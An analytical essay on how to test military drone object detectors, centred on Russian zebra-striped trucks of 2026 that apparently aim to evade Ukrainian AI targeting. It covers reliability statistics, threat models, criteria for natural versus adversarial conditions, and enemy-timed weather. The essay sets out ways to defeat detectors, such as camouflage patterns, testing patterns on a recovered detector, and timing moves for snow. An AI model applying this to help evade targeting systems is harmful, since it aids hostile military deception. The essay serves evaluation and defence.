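# Where natural variation ends and deliberate attack begins in military AI threat models

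## Two kinds of test evidence and the painted trucks of 2026

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find vehicles, aircraft and people in images from drones and other sensors. Before they rely on it, they want evidence that it works, which mostly comes in two forms. Testers can run the software on a random sample of ordinary cases and estimate how often it fails. They can also act as an attacker, try to make it fail, and record how badly it performs. The second kind of test needs a threat model, a list of what testers assume an attacker wants, knows and can do.

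The division is easy to apply to fog or a hacked camera feed, but harder with camouflage and similar measures, which look like part of the ordinary scene although an opponent put them there on purpose. Russian trucks in Ukraine were a good example in early summer 2026.

### The striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in black and white stripes began to circulate online. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* relays a 30 May report from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express about a single KamAZ truck. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described Ural and KamAZ trucks in at least two designs, one with zebra-like bands and the other with a swirling pattern more like leaves. The paint covered nearly everything, including the tyres. Newdick could not tell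 whether crews had painted the trucks black first or had only added white over the usual dark green.

Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the Hornet, a cheap US-made attack drone with a polystyrene body. According to RFE/RL, an operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it without further steering. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays reporting by The Telegraph, reports that the Hornet was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. It also cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May alone, which gave Russian drivers a strong reason to look for countermeasures.

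The idea that the paint is aimed at software is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Newdick writes that the paint "appears designed" for this. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) calls the scheme an experiment and says it is believed to have this purpose. In a France 24 report, reprinted by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Russian military bloggers state the purpose outright, and James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, says the aim is "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting. None of these reports quotes a Russian official. The best argument for the inference is that stripes make a truck much easier for a human to see, so it is hard to think of another reason to paint them.

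The purpose of other paint jobs is less clear. In August, TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reported that Russians were repainting blue military trucks orange. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, offered three possible explanations without claiming to know which was right: a fashion for autumn, a shortage of blue paint, or an attempt to confuse AI.

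Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dazzling patterns "would certainly have an effect" on the drone's performance if they are missing from its database. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images the software learned from. He expected any one design to work only for a short time. Ukraine would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. The second, swirling pattern may already be such a change, or another crew may simply have chosen a different design.

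Retraining could even turn the stripes into a liability. Newdick points out that a drone could learn to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. Branka Marijan of the research institute Project Ploughshares sees a risk in retraining too eagerly, because a system that strongly favors one pattern may start flagging things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

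A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he would not discuss specifics. In an article from The Economist that Infobae published in Spanish as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), Brave1 added that Ukraine was adapting faster, a claim outsiders have no way to check.

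### Does the paint work?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement. The closest thing to a test comes from Two Majors, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the channel tried the pattern on Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three recognised both the truck and the attempt at camouflage. This is weak evidence about a Hornet drone, because those are general-purpose systems running in data centres, while the drone carries its own, presumably much smaller, detector and sees the truck from the air.

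UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos" but gave no figures. His statement could be true even if the paint defeated every detector in Ukraine, because a human pilot watching a video feed can still see a striped truck. Newdick guesses that the paint is meant for an earlier stage, when a drone searches by itself and has not yet shown anything to an operator.

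The stripes' effect also depends on the sensor. Paint changes what an ordinary camera records, while a thermal camera picks up heat from the engine and body. Marijan thinks the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, is more cautious, saying the result depends on how the drone combines its two kinds of camera and whether the paint lowers the heat signature.

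In one older precedent, Russian crews laid tyres across the wings of parked bombers in 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. By her account, crude physical changes can work on some models, but she gave no failure rate, and recognising aircraft from above is a different problem from recognising trucks on a road.

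A proper measurement would be simple. Someone would fly the real detector over the same trucks with and without stripes, on the same roads and at the same heights, and count how often it missed them. The Hornet's maker and the Ukrainian forces are best placed to do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

### How a detector learns

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("truck") and a score for how strongly the image matches that label. Developers train it on a large set of images in which people have already marked the objects. For each image, a formula measures how far the model's output is from the human label, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the model associates labels with visual features such as colours, textures and edges, without anyone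 having written a rule for what a truck is.

In use, the operator or developer sets a threshold, and the system discards any box that scores below it. Stripes therefore only need to push a truck's score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the stripes lower the score from 0.9 to 0.4, the system discards the box and the drone flies on.

A model's training images determine which features it relies on. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 360 training photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, 24 of each, all without camouflage, and then tests on vehicles under foliage, netting and special coverings. Because no training photograph shows a net, a model trained on such a set may have learned to tell two similar howitzers apart by exactly the details that a net hides.

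This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. One can think of the training set as a sample from one probability distribution over images and labels, and the battlefield data as a sample from another. A striped KamAZ is still a KamAZ, so the correct label stays the same, but the kind of image with that label changes. An input far from anything in the training data is out of distribution.

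The model may still detect a striped truck, since detectors often cope with things they have never seen and the truck still has a cab, wheels and a shadow. But good results on plain trucks are no longer a reliable guide. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", meaning that models often rely on very specific features and miss the object when those features are absent.

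### The statistical claim

A statistical claim here is a claim, based on randomly sampled tests, that the failure rate in ordinary use is below some figure at some level of confidence. The simplest version comes from a test with no failures.

Let R be the probability that the system succeeds on a single trial, for example that it finds one truck on one pass. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers want a clean run to be strong evidence, so they ask how long it must be before a system with reliability of only R would be unlikely to produce it. If C is the confidence they want, they need Rⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

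n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. The price rises steeply from there. A claim of 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 clean trials. One failure is also expensive: testers who allow for a single miss need 473 trials to support the original 99%.

The 95% means that a detector with a true reliability below 99% would pass all 299 trials less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the detector is good.

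The formula assumes, without stating it, that use will resemble the test sample. Testers draw their trials from an operational profile, which lists the conditions the system will meet (snow, viewing angle, netting and so on) and how often each occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 0.05% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and that the test sample contained no stripes. The detector has about an 86% chance of passing the 299 trials, and the claim of 99% reliability is true on the day of the test. The claim becomes false once roughly one truck in forty has stripes. If half of them do, the detector misses about 20% of all trucks. The software has not changed, and a Russian officer decides how many trucks to paint.

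Retraining alone does not restore the old claim either, because the 299 trials tested the model before it was retrained. Both testers and developers therefore have to redo work after each round of repainting and retraining.

### The adversarial claim

An adversarial claim is a statement about how the system performs against the worst that an attacker with stated abilities can do. It needs no frequencies. Testers write down a set A of permitted actions, and the quantity of interest is the lowest performance that any action in A produces:

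worst case = minimum of performance(a), over all a in A

For the trucks, A might be "any pattern in two colours of matt paint, on any outer surface".

Testers can investigate this minimum in two ways. The first is to try many patterns, by hand or by computer, and keep the most damaging one. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which purpose-made patterns on clothing or vehicles significantly reduced detection. But a more patient attacker may find a worse pattern than the testers did. The second way is to prove mathematically that no action in A pushes performance below a given level. A proof covers the whole set, but the set has to be simple enough to reason about, such as very small changes to the brightness of each pixel. The set of all ways to paint a truck is far too complex.

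Either way, the claim is only as good as the threat model behind it, and several are possible for the trucks. In the most modest, the attacker wants to evade the automatic search, has white paint and a brush, and knows only that the drones use cameras and AI. A more worrying one involves a captured drone. Lenta.ru's report mentions a photograph from May of a Hornet stuck on the roof of a Russian van, and if engineers could recover a working detector from a drone like that, they could test patterns on it before painting any trucks. There is no public sign that they have. An attacker can also always try something the threat model leaves out. In August, Kikar HaShabbat's *כדור דיסקו נייד* described a Russian van covered in mirror panels, which tests against paint would not have included.

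### Where the stripes belong

Showing that a weapon is fit for use takes both test results and an assurance argument, the written reasoning that links the evidence to the conclusion. A short argument for a truck detector might have four steps: the system missed no truck in 299 random trials; the trials were representative of the roads where it will fly; it withstood the attacks in the threat model; so it is fit to search those roads. The striped truck could bear on the second step, as a sign that the trials were not representative, or on the third, as an attack that the threat model left out.

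There is a decent case for placing the striped trucks in the second step. The stripes are ordinary paint, and nothing suggests that anyone computed the pattern. Once enough of these trucks are on the road, a tester can photograph them, estimate their share of traffic and add them to the profile, much as one would add mud. But somebody apparently chose the stripes because a detector might fail on them, and unlike mud, they can be changed next month in response to a retrained model. That seems much closer to the attacker in the third step. A team that tests only for weather and wear could reasonably leave the stripes to its colleagues who handle attacks. Those colleagues, busy with computed patterns and tampered data, could just as reasonably treat white paint as ordinary variation. It is therefore unclear which of the two claims should have covered the truck.

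## What makes a condition natural or adversarial

Whether a striped truck counts as an attack depends on what makes a condition "adversarial". Researchers use at least four tests for this, and they don't always say which one they are using. The tests all classify fog as natural and a hacked camera feed as adversarial, which may be why few people distinguish between them. They give different answers for enemy-chosen conditions, which are physically ordinary states of the battlefield that an opponent brings about, or waits for, to gain an advantage.

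On each of the four criteria, a condition is adversarial if the statement is true of it:

1. Intent: someone brought the condition about, or took advantage of it, in order to do harm.
2. Form: someone edited the signal, such as an image file or a video feed. If the scene in front of the camera really looked that way, the condition is natural.
3. Search: someone tried out alternatives on the model, or on a stand-in for it, and kept one that made it fail.
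4. Dependence: the condition becomes more frequent because the system is weak to it.

Let P(c | m) be the share of cases in which condition c turns up when a force uses model m. Condition c is independent of the model if this share is the same for every model, and dependent if it is higher for models that handle c badly. To apply this definition, we can ask whether c would become rarer if the drones got a detector that handled it perfectly, the enemy found out, and nothing else changed. Snow would fall as often as before, but the enemy should stop using stripes if their only use was to fool the old detector.

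### Intent

Engineers who analyse power stations or door locks tend to classify conditions by motive. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) defines safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses the contrast between malicious and accidental causes to compare what "safety" and "security" mean in power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications, and finds that the sectors' definitions overlap and contradict one another.

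Whether analysts classify a condition as natural or adversarial affects how they calculate the probability of failure. Suppose either of two events would make a system fail, and their probabilities are 10% and 20%. According to Kolb and colleagues, analysts of accidental failures add the two and subtract the overlap, which gives 28% if the events are independent. Analysts of attacks take the larger figure, 20%, presumably because an attacker picks the more promising route. An analyst who treats stripes as an accident when they are an attack, or the reverse, will therefore use the wrong calculation.

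On a battlefield, though, intent is too broad a test and too hard to observe. Almost everything an enemy does is meant to harm someone, including driving the truck. A narrower test would ask whether the enemy meant to defeat the detector, but this requires knowing why a crew chose a particular paint. The orange trucks of August, for example, had three possible explanations, including a shortage of blue paint.

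A different engineering rule does not depend on motive. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, relays Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. The rule is useful for a reactor but of little use for a detector. Snow and paint both reach the camera from the surroundings, and either can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, so each counts as both a safety and a security problem.

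### Form

Machine-learning researchers more often classify a condition by whether the image was altered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a distribution shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images specifically to test robustness. A photograph of real fog is therefore natural, while a clear photograph with fog added digitally is synthetic. An unmodified photograph of a tank under netting also counts as natural, because the net was part of the scene.

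A computed pattern is a visible pattern whose shapes or colours someone searched for by computer to make a detector fail. If a crew paints one on a truck and a drone photographs the truck, nobody has modified the image. A classification based on image modification therefore puts the pattern in the same category as fog, even though the pattern is much more hostile.

Taori and colleagues had a good reason to draw the line where they did. They found that robustness to edited images often carried over little or not at all to unmodified ones. A tester who adds digital snow to old photographs should therefore not assume that the result holds for real snow. (Their models and everyday photographs date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different for a current military detector.)

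But their definition leaves out how the images were chosen. One of their natural test sets is ImageNet-A, whose makers downloaded many photographs and kept those that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Another test takes short runs of video and scores each classifier on the frame it handles worst. Both tests leave the images unaltered but select for failures. On ImageNet-A, classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Those scores largely reflect how the makers picked the photographs, and are little evidence of how often those classifiers fail on ordinary ones.

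The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers both form and intent in its *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave, and the main text describes attacks of this type as deliberate interference. NIST applies "modified" broadly, with examples that include stickers on road signs and a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service. By that standard, a striped truck would probably qualify, but an armoured column that waits for snow would not, because it modifies nothing.

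*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), which summarises 380 papers, describes adversarial changes as imperceptible and non-random, and natural ones as commonly witnessed noise that is more likely to occur in the real world. Zebra stripes on a KamAZ truck fit neither description, because they are highly visible and were uncommon before May 2026.

### Search

An attacker with full knowledge of a model can calculate which changes will degrade its performance most. One who knows less can submit inputs and watch the results, or train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the real one. NIST covers all of these methods, and many people picture them when they hear "adversarial".

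People often search for inputs that a model handles badly without meaning it harm. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) wanted classifiers that cope with snow, haze and poor light. They used software that had learned how such conditions change a picture, searched among the possible changes for difficult cases, and trained the classifier on them. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points on some tests. The search targeted the classifier's weaknesses, but it stayed within natural variation and was meant to improve the classifier.

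Real attackers often don't use computer optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Under a definition that required computer optimisation, those pages would count as natural, even though attackers had altered them deliberately.

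Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. They sort attackers by what they may do, and their five types fit the battlefield fairly well:

- An attacker who may make only changes that no human could notice. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that requires this.
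- An attacker who starts from a given object and may change anything as long as the content survives. A crew with a truck and some paint is in this position.
- An attacker who may supply anything that looks real to a person, as with a good decoy.
- An attacker who may supply anything that carries a required payload. An army that designs a new vehicle needs it to move soldiers, but is otherwise free.
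- An attacker with no restrictions, such as someone who controls the video feed.

In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. An attacker with access to the test data could submit ordinary samples until the model fails on one. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable to this. A military equivalent would be a commander who learns that drones miss trucks on a certain type of road at dusk and drives there at that time.

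### Two trucks with the same paint

Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Either a vandal or the wind could have knocked it down, and a passing car's camera would record the same thing in both cases.

Two KamAZ trucks could have identical stripes for different reasons. The driver of one painted them on a whim, while an engineer designed the other's by testing thousands of patterns on a recovered detector and keeping the one that degraded detection most. If the trucks park in turn on the same spot in the same light, the detector receives the same image and returns the same score, so neither the image nor the score can be used to tell which pattern was designed as an attack.

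Suppose the detector misses both paint jobs. The two misses support different conclusions because the driver and the engineer chose their paint differently. The driver painted on a whim, so the result is something like a random draw from all the odd things a driver might paint. If the detector fails on that, it probably fails on many other odd paint jobs, and testers should worry about paint in general. The engineer picked the pattern that was hardest for the detector out of thousands, so a detector that misses it might still handle nearly all the others.

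The engineer can also send a stencil to the whole fleet, whereas other drivers are unlikely to choose the same stripes on a whim. When Ukraine retrains its model, the engineer designs a new pattern to fool it, while the first driver keeps his stripes because he likes them.

Search is not a reliable criterion, because a pattern's origin is a fallible clue to how often it will appear in future. Suppose the whimsical driver keeps coming home while his neighbours do not, and the survivors copy his paint. The pattern spreads because the detector misses it, even though nobody has computed anything and the drivers may not know that the drones use AI. By contrast, if the engineer's only truck burned in its depot along with the stencil, the computed pattern would never appear again.

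### Eight cases

The table applies the criteria to eight cases. Several entries are judgements that could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Intent: meant to harm? | Form: signal edited? | Search: tried against the model? | Dependence: more frequent because the system is weak to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | No | No | No | No |
| An advance timed for snow | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if poor detection is the reason for the timing |
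| Foliage over a parked truck | Yes if the crew is hiding, no if it wants shade | No | No | In part |
| A computed pattern on a truck | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once crews use it in the field |
| A mannequin posing as a soldier | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes, if detectors fall for it |
| A metal cage against drones | Yes, but aimed at the drone's explosive | No | No | Mostly no |
| A new type of vehicle | Yes, but rarely aimed at the detector | No | No | Usually no at first |
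| An altered data feed | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

If the test is form, only the altered feed counts as adversarial, and if the test is search, only the computed pattern reliably does. Both tests therefore classify most conditions that the enemy chooses as natural. If the test is intent, read broadly, nearly everything except the weather counts as adversarial.

Crews weld cages onto vehicles so that drones explode before reaching the hull. A cage also changes the vehicle's outline, which may cause a detector to miss it. Crews would keep the cages even if detectors learned to handle them, because cages would still stop drones. So although the cage is deliberate and hostile, testers can treat it much like mud, by counting how many vehicles have one and adding them to the operational profile. This would no longer hold if crews began choosing cage shapes for their effect on cameras.

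Intent seems likely for the stripes, but nobody edited the signal, and there is no sign that anyone searched for an effective pattern. Dependence is unknown until someone measures whether the paint works. If it doesn't, its popularity reflects only what Russian crews believe, and the number of striped trucks can rise without affecting the failure rate.

### Why dependence matters for a failure estimate

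The argument for giving dependence priority applies only to judging whether a measured failure rate will hold in use. It has five premises.

1. A system's overall failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs. If f(c, m) is the rate at which model m fails in condition c, the overall rate is the sum of P(c | m) × f(c, m) over all conditions.
2. As with the 299 trials, a random-sample result carries over only if the shares in use are about the same as in the test.
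3. If the shares change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, testers can count again and reweight their results. The new shares remain valid when developers update the model.
4. If the shares change because of the model's weaknesses, they move towards conditions in which it fails more often. The old estimate is then too low, and new shares remain valid only until one side changes something.
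5. Intent, form and search do not appear in the sum. They affect the failure rate only through how often a condition occurs or how badly the model handles it.

It follows that someone who wants to know whether an estimate will last should mainly ask about dependence.

Gilmer and colleagues support the third and fourth premises. They point out that any procedure for making inputs that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure uses the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample. They also report that on one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. They add that nobody had shown such a tight relationship between average error and vulnerability to attack for image datasets, but the result is still a reason not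 to rely on a low average error rate when an opponent chooses the inputs.

The third premise is a little too generous. Testers cannot reweight a result they never measured, so a new vehicle can ruin an estimate even without any dependence. The fourth premise assumes that the opponent learns roughly what works. This is plausible when the opponent can see which trucks come back, but the learning is slower if crews cannot tell why a drone missed them.

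The fifth premise seems the most open to dispute. Suppose testers measured the failure rate for "painted trucks" using ordinary paint. A computed pattern raises the failure rate in that category without changing the share of painted trucks, so search seems to matter on its own. One can answer by dividing the category more finely, so that the computed pattern becomes a separate condition whose share rose from zero because the model is weak to it. This preserves the argument, but the formula may be impossible to fill in even if it is correct, because testers would need a list of conditions that includes patterns nobody has invented yet.

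In the Gilmer paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow suggests, as his own view, choosing between models by approximating the conditions they will really meet, including how often an attacker will be present. In his example, a model hardened against one type of attack makes more errors on clean images, so it is worth choosing over an ordinary model only if that attack occurs at least 7.1% of the time. This approach is sensible, but it treats the attack's frequency as fixed. A dependent attack will be more common against the ordinary model than against the hardened one, so the buyer needs a separate estimate of its frequency for each model.

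### Camouflage that was never aimed at AI

Armies hid equipment under nets and branches long before automated detectors existed, and a crew that pulls a net over a howitzer today may be trying to hide it from a pilot or an observer with binoculars. A critic could therefore argue that netting has nothing to do with the model's weaknesses and that testers should count it as a natural condition, like mud.

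Much of the netting over enemy vehicles would be there anyway, but some may appear because crews learn that drones miss netted vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews would cover 60% of their trucks whatever the drones could see, and that they cover 75% once they learn that nets defeat the detector. The 60% belongs in the operational profile. The other 15 points are a response to the model and may shrink or grow when it changes. If crews don't respond to the model, netting is natural in a failure estimate, even though an enemy hung every net on purpose.

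The two parts would be hard to separate in practice. Analysts could compare the share of trucks covered with nets before and after a model update, but the season, the front line and the enemy's other concerns would also have changed.

Old camouflage also came from a search, in a sense. Generations of designers tried out patterns on human observers and kept what worked, so the human eye was an unintended stand-in for the detector. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguises deceive human defenders too, so the problem is not specific to machine learning. Only experiments can show whether something that hides a truck from a person also hides it from software. The zebra stripes, if they work, would do the opposite and fool software but not people.

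The other three criteria are still useful for other purposes. Intent helps with forecasting, because an opponent who wants the detector to fail will probably keep looking for ways to defeat it. Intent also matters to anyone assigning blame. Engineers can use form to work out where a defence can go. For example, a digital signature can reveal that someone altered a video feed, but it cannot protect against paint on the object being filmed.

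A force can decide what to protect by considering how an attacker would search for ways to fool its detector. If the search requires a copy of the detector, it makes sense to stop the enemy from recovering one from a crashed drone. This may help less than one would hope, though. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle, with no access to the model's internals or training data. The median number of attempts before it made a mistake was six. Digits are much simpler than trucks, but an army with a few dozen trucks and several colours of paint could make six attempts.

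## Weather and terrain chosen by the enemy

The simplest way for an army to choose the conditions a detector faces is to choose when and where to move its trucks. It doesn't have to alter the trucks with paint or netting, or steal the detector.

Armies used weather and terrain to their advantage long before AI detectors existed. In December 1944, Germany attacked through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg. Allied aircraft dominated the skies, so German planners wanted to start in bad flying weather. Forests helped hide the build-up, and fog and low cloud kept most Allied aircraft out of the battle for about a week. When the sky cleared on 23 December, those aircraft began attacking German columns and supply lines in large numbers.

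The Germans could use cloud to hide their tanks without disguising any of them. Their planners would have had much less reason to want cloud if Allied pilots had been able to find tanks through it. The bad weather was therefore a dependent condition, even though nobody controlled the weather.

### A detector that struggles in snow

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's detector searches for trucks in three types of weather.

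| Weather | Share of use | Trucks missed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Fog | 8% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| Snow | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| All weather | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1 points |

The detector misses 2.1% of trucks on average, but 40% of trucks in snow. If the enemy moves trucks only when it snows, the overall miss rate rises about 19-fold, even though the software and the frequency of snow haven't changed.

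Few armies could time every journey like this. Let s be the share of encounters that the enemy times for the worst weather, and suppose the rest happen in the usual mix. The failure rate is then

r = (1 − s) × average + s × worst

If the enemy chooses the timing of a quarter of encounters, the failure rate r is 0.75 × 2.1% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 11.6%. Choosing the timing of about one encounter in 18 is enough to double the rate from 2.1% to 4.2%.

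The enemy can benefit without knowing that snow is the worst condition for the detector. If a commander keeps the trucks at home on clear days, four-fifths of the remaining days are foggy and one-fifth are snowy, so the detector misses 12% of them (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%) when the trucks do go out.

### Why random trials hide the problem

In a random sample of 299 trials, about 269 would take place in clear weather, 24 in fog and six in snow. This detector would miss about six trucks in total, two or three of them in snow. Testers who recorded only the total would correctly report a failure rate of about 2%. Testers who sorted the results by weather might suspect that the detector does worse in snow, but they would have very little evidence. If they saw two misses in six snow trials, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in snow would run from about 4% to 78%.

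A stricter test of average reliability doesn't solve this. Imagine a detector that never misses a truck in clear weather or fog but misses half of them in snow. If 2% of the trucks appear in snow, its average failure rate is 1%, so it has the 99% reliability that the 299 trials were meant to show, and more random trials would only confirm that.

To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of trucks in snow, testers need 59 snow trials without a miss, by the same zero-failure formula as before. If they sampled weather at random, they would need about 2,950 trials to collect 59 in snow. They need only 59 if they wait for snow, as the enemy would. Running 59 trials in each of the three types of weather would take 177, fewer than the original 299, but the target would be 95% reliability in each type rather than 99% overall.

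The 59 trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that weather persists for minutes, so the conditions around a camera at a given moment are not a random draw from all the conditions in a test set. A team that flew 59 passes over one road during one snowfall would learn much less about snow in general than about that snowfall.

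"Snow" may also be too broad a category. The detector might work in snow at noon on an open road but fail in snow at dusk among trees, and the enemy needs to find only one combination where it fails. If testers describe each scene by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take more than 60,000 trials.

### Average and chosen conditions in experiments

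Several researchers have measured the gap between average conditions and those an enemy would choose by showing a model several versions of the same picture and scoring only the one it handles worst. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. It used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of pictures that a standard model labelled correctly.

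| Rotation and shift | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One chosen at random | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten chosen at random | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on a full grid of combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a random rotation and shift lowered the model's accuracy by about 32 points, and choosing the worst of ten random tries lowered it by another 41. An attack that used the model's internal values to calculate which way to turn the picture did much less damage than the ten random tries, leaving accuracy at 62.7%. As with the lines drawn across handwritten digits, the attacker did not need access to the model's internals.

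After the researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 model on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, the retrained model scored 90.9% on random rotations and shifts, slightly higher than its 90.0% on unaltered pictures. But its worst-case accuracy on the full grid was still only 58.9%. A tester who sampled at random would have wrongly concluded that rotation was no longer a problem.

These figures probably overstate how much an army could gain by choosing its weather. The attacker in the experiment picked a different rotation for each picture after seeing the results, whereas a commander picks one snowy day for a whole convoy. The results of the ten tries on each picture were also correlated. If they had been independent, the model would have labelled all ten versions correctly for less than 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but it did so for 20%. Some pictures are evidently easy to label from almost any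 angle, so some trucks may be easy to spot in almost any weather.

*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy drops across similar, unedited video frames. The researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or roughly a third of a second in each direction. Human reviewers removed any frame that looked noticeably different from the chosen one. When each model was scored on the remaining frame it handled worst in each video, median classification accuracy fell by 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, the median fall was 14 points of mAP, the standard detection score out of 100.

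A truck driver can't choose which video frame a drone sees him in, and the drone sees all of them. If the drone misses the truck in one frame, it may well detect it in the next. Snow is a bigger problem for the drone because it affects every frame.

The gap between random and deliberately chosen changes is widest when an attacker can edit individual pixels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, reports that random noise usually has to be very large to fool a neural network, while a tiny, carefully chosen change can fool it on virtually any image. An enemy who can choose only the time and place has far fewer options, so results for edited pixels are a poor guide to how much the choice of weather matters.

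### Detectors in real and simulated bad weather

Tests in bad weather are closer to the military case, although most use street scenes filmed from cars. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest drop in detection score was 62.9%, at night. On average across the four conditions, however, even the weakest detector kept about 69% of its clear-weather score. An average over only bad conditions can therefore still look much better than the worst case.

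The exact numbers are uncertain. The clear pictures and the bad-weather pictures came from two different collections, so differences in cameras and locations may explain part of the drop. The night pictures also contained only 22 trucks, which the overall score weights as heavily as 2,000 cars.

The label "fog" can cover very different conditions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added digital fog at ten levels of thickness to footage of small drones in flight. The detection score dropped by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and much of the loss came in light to moderate fog, so an enemy might not have to wait for very thick fog. Training the detector on foggy footage improved its performance at every level of fog, but it still collapsed in the thickest fog and lost 9.1% of its accuracy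 in clear skies. Because the fog was digital, real fog could give different results.

### Maven in the snow

The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. Its early models were trained mostly on footage of the Middle East. York (2024) relays figures from Bloomberg in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

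York gives no figure for how well soldiers spot tanks in snow, so it is unclear how much of Maven's drop in performance was due to a weakness in the software and how much to snow making tanks harder for anyone to see.

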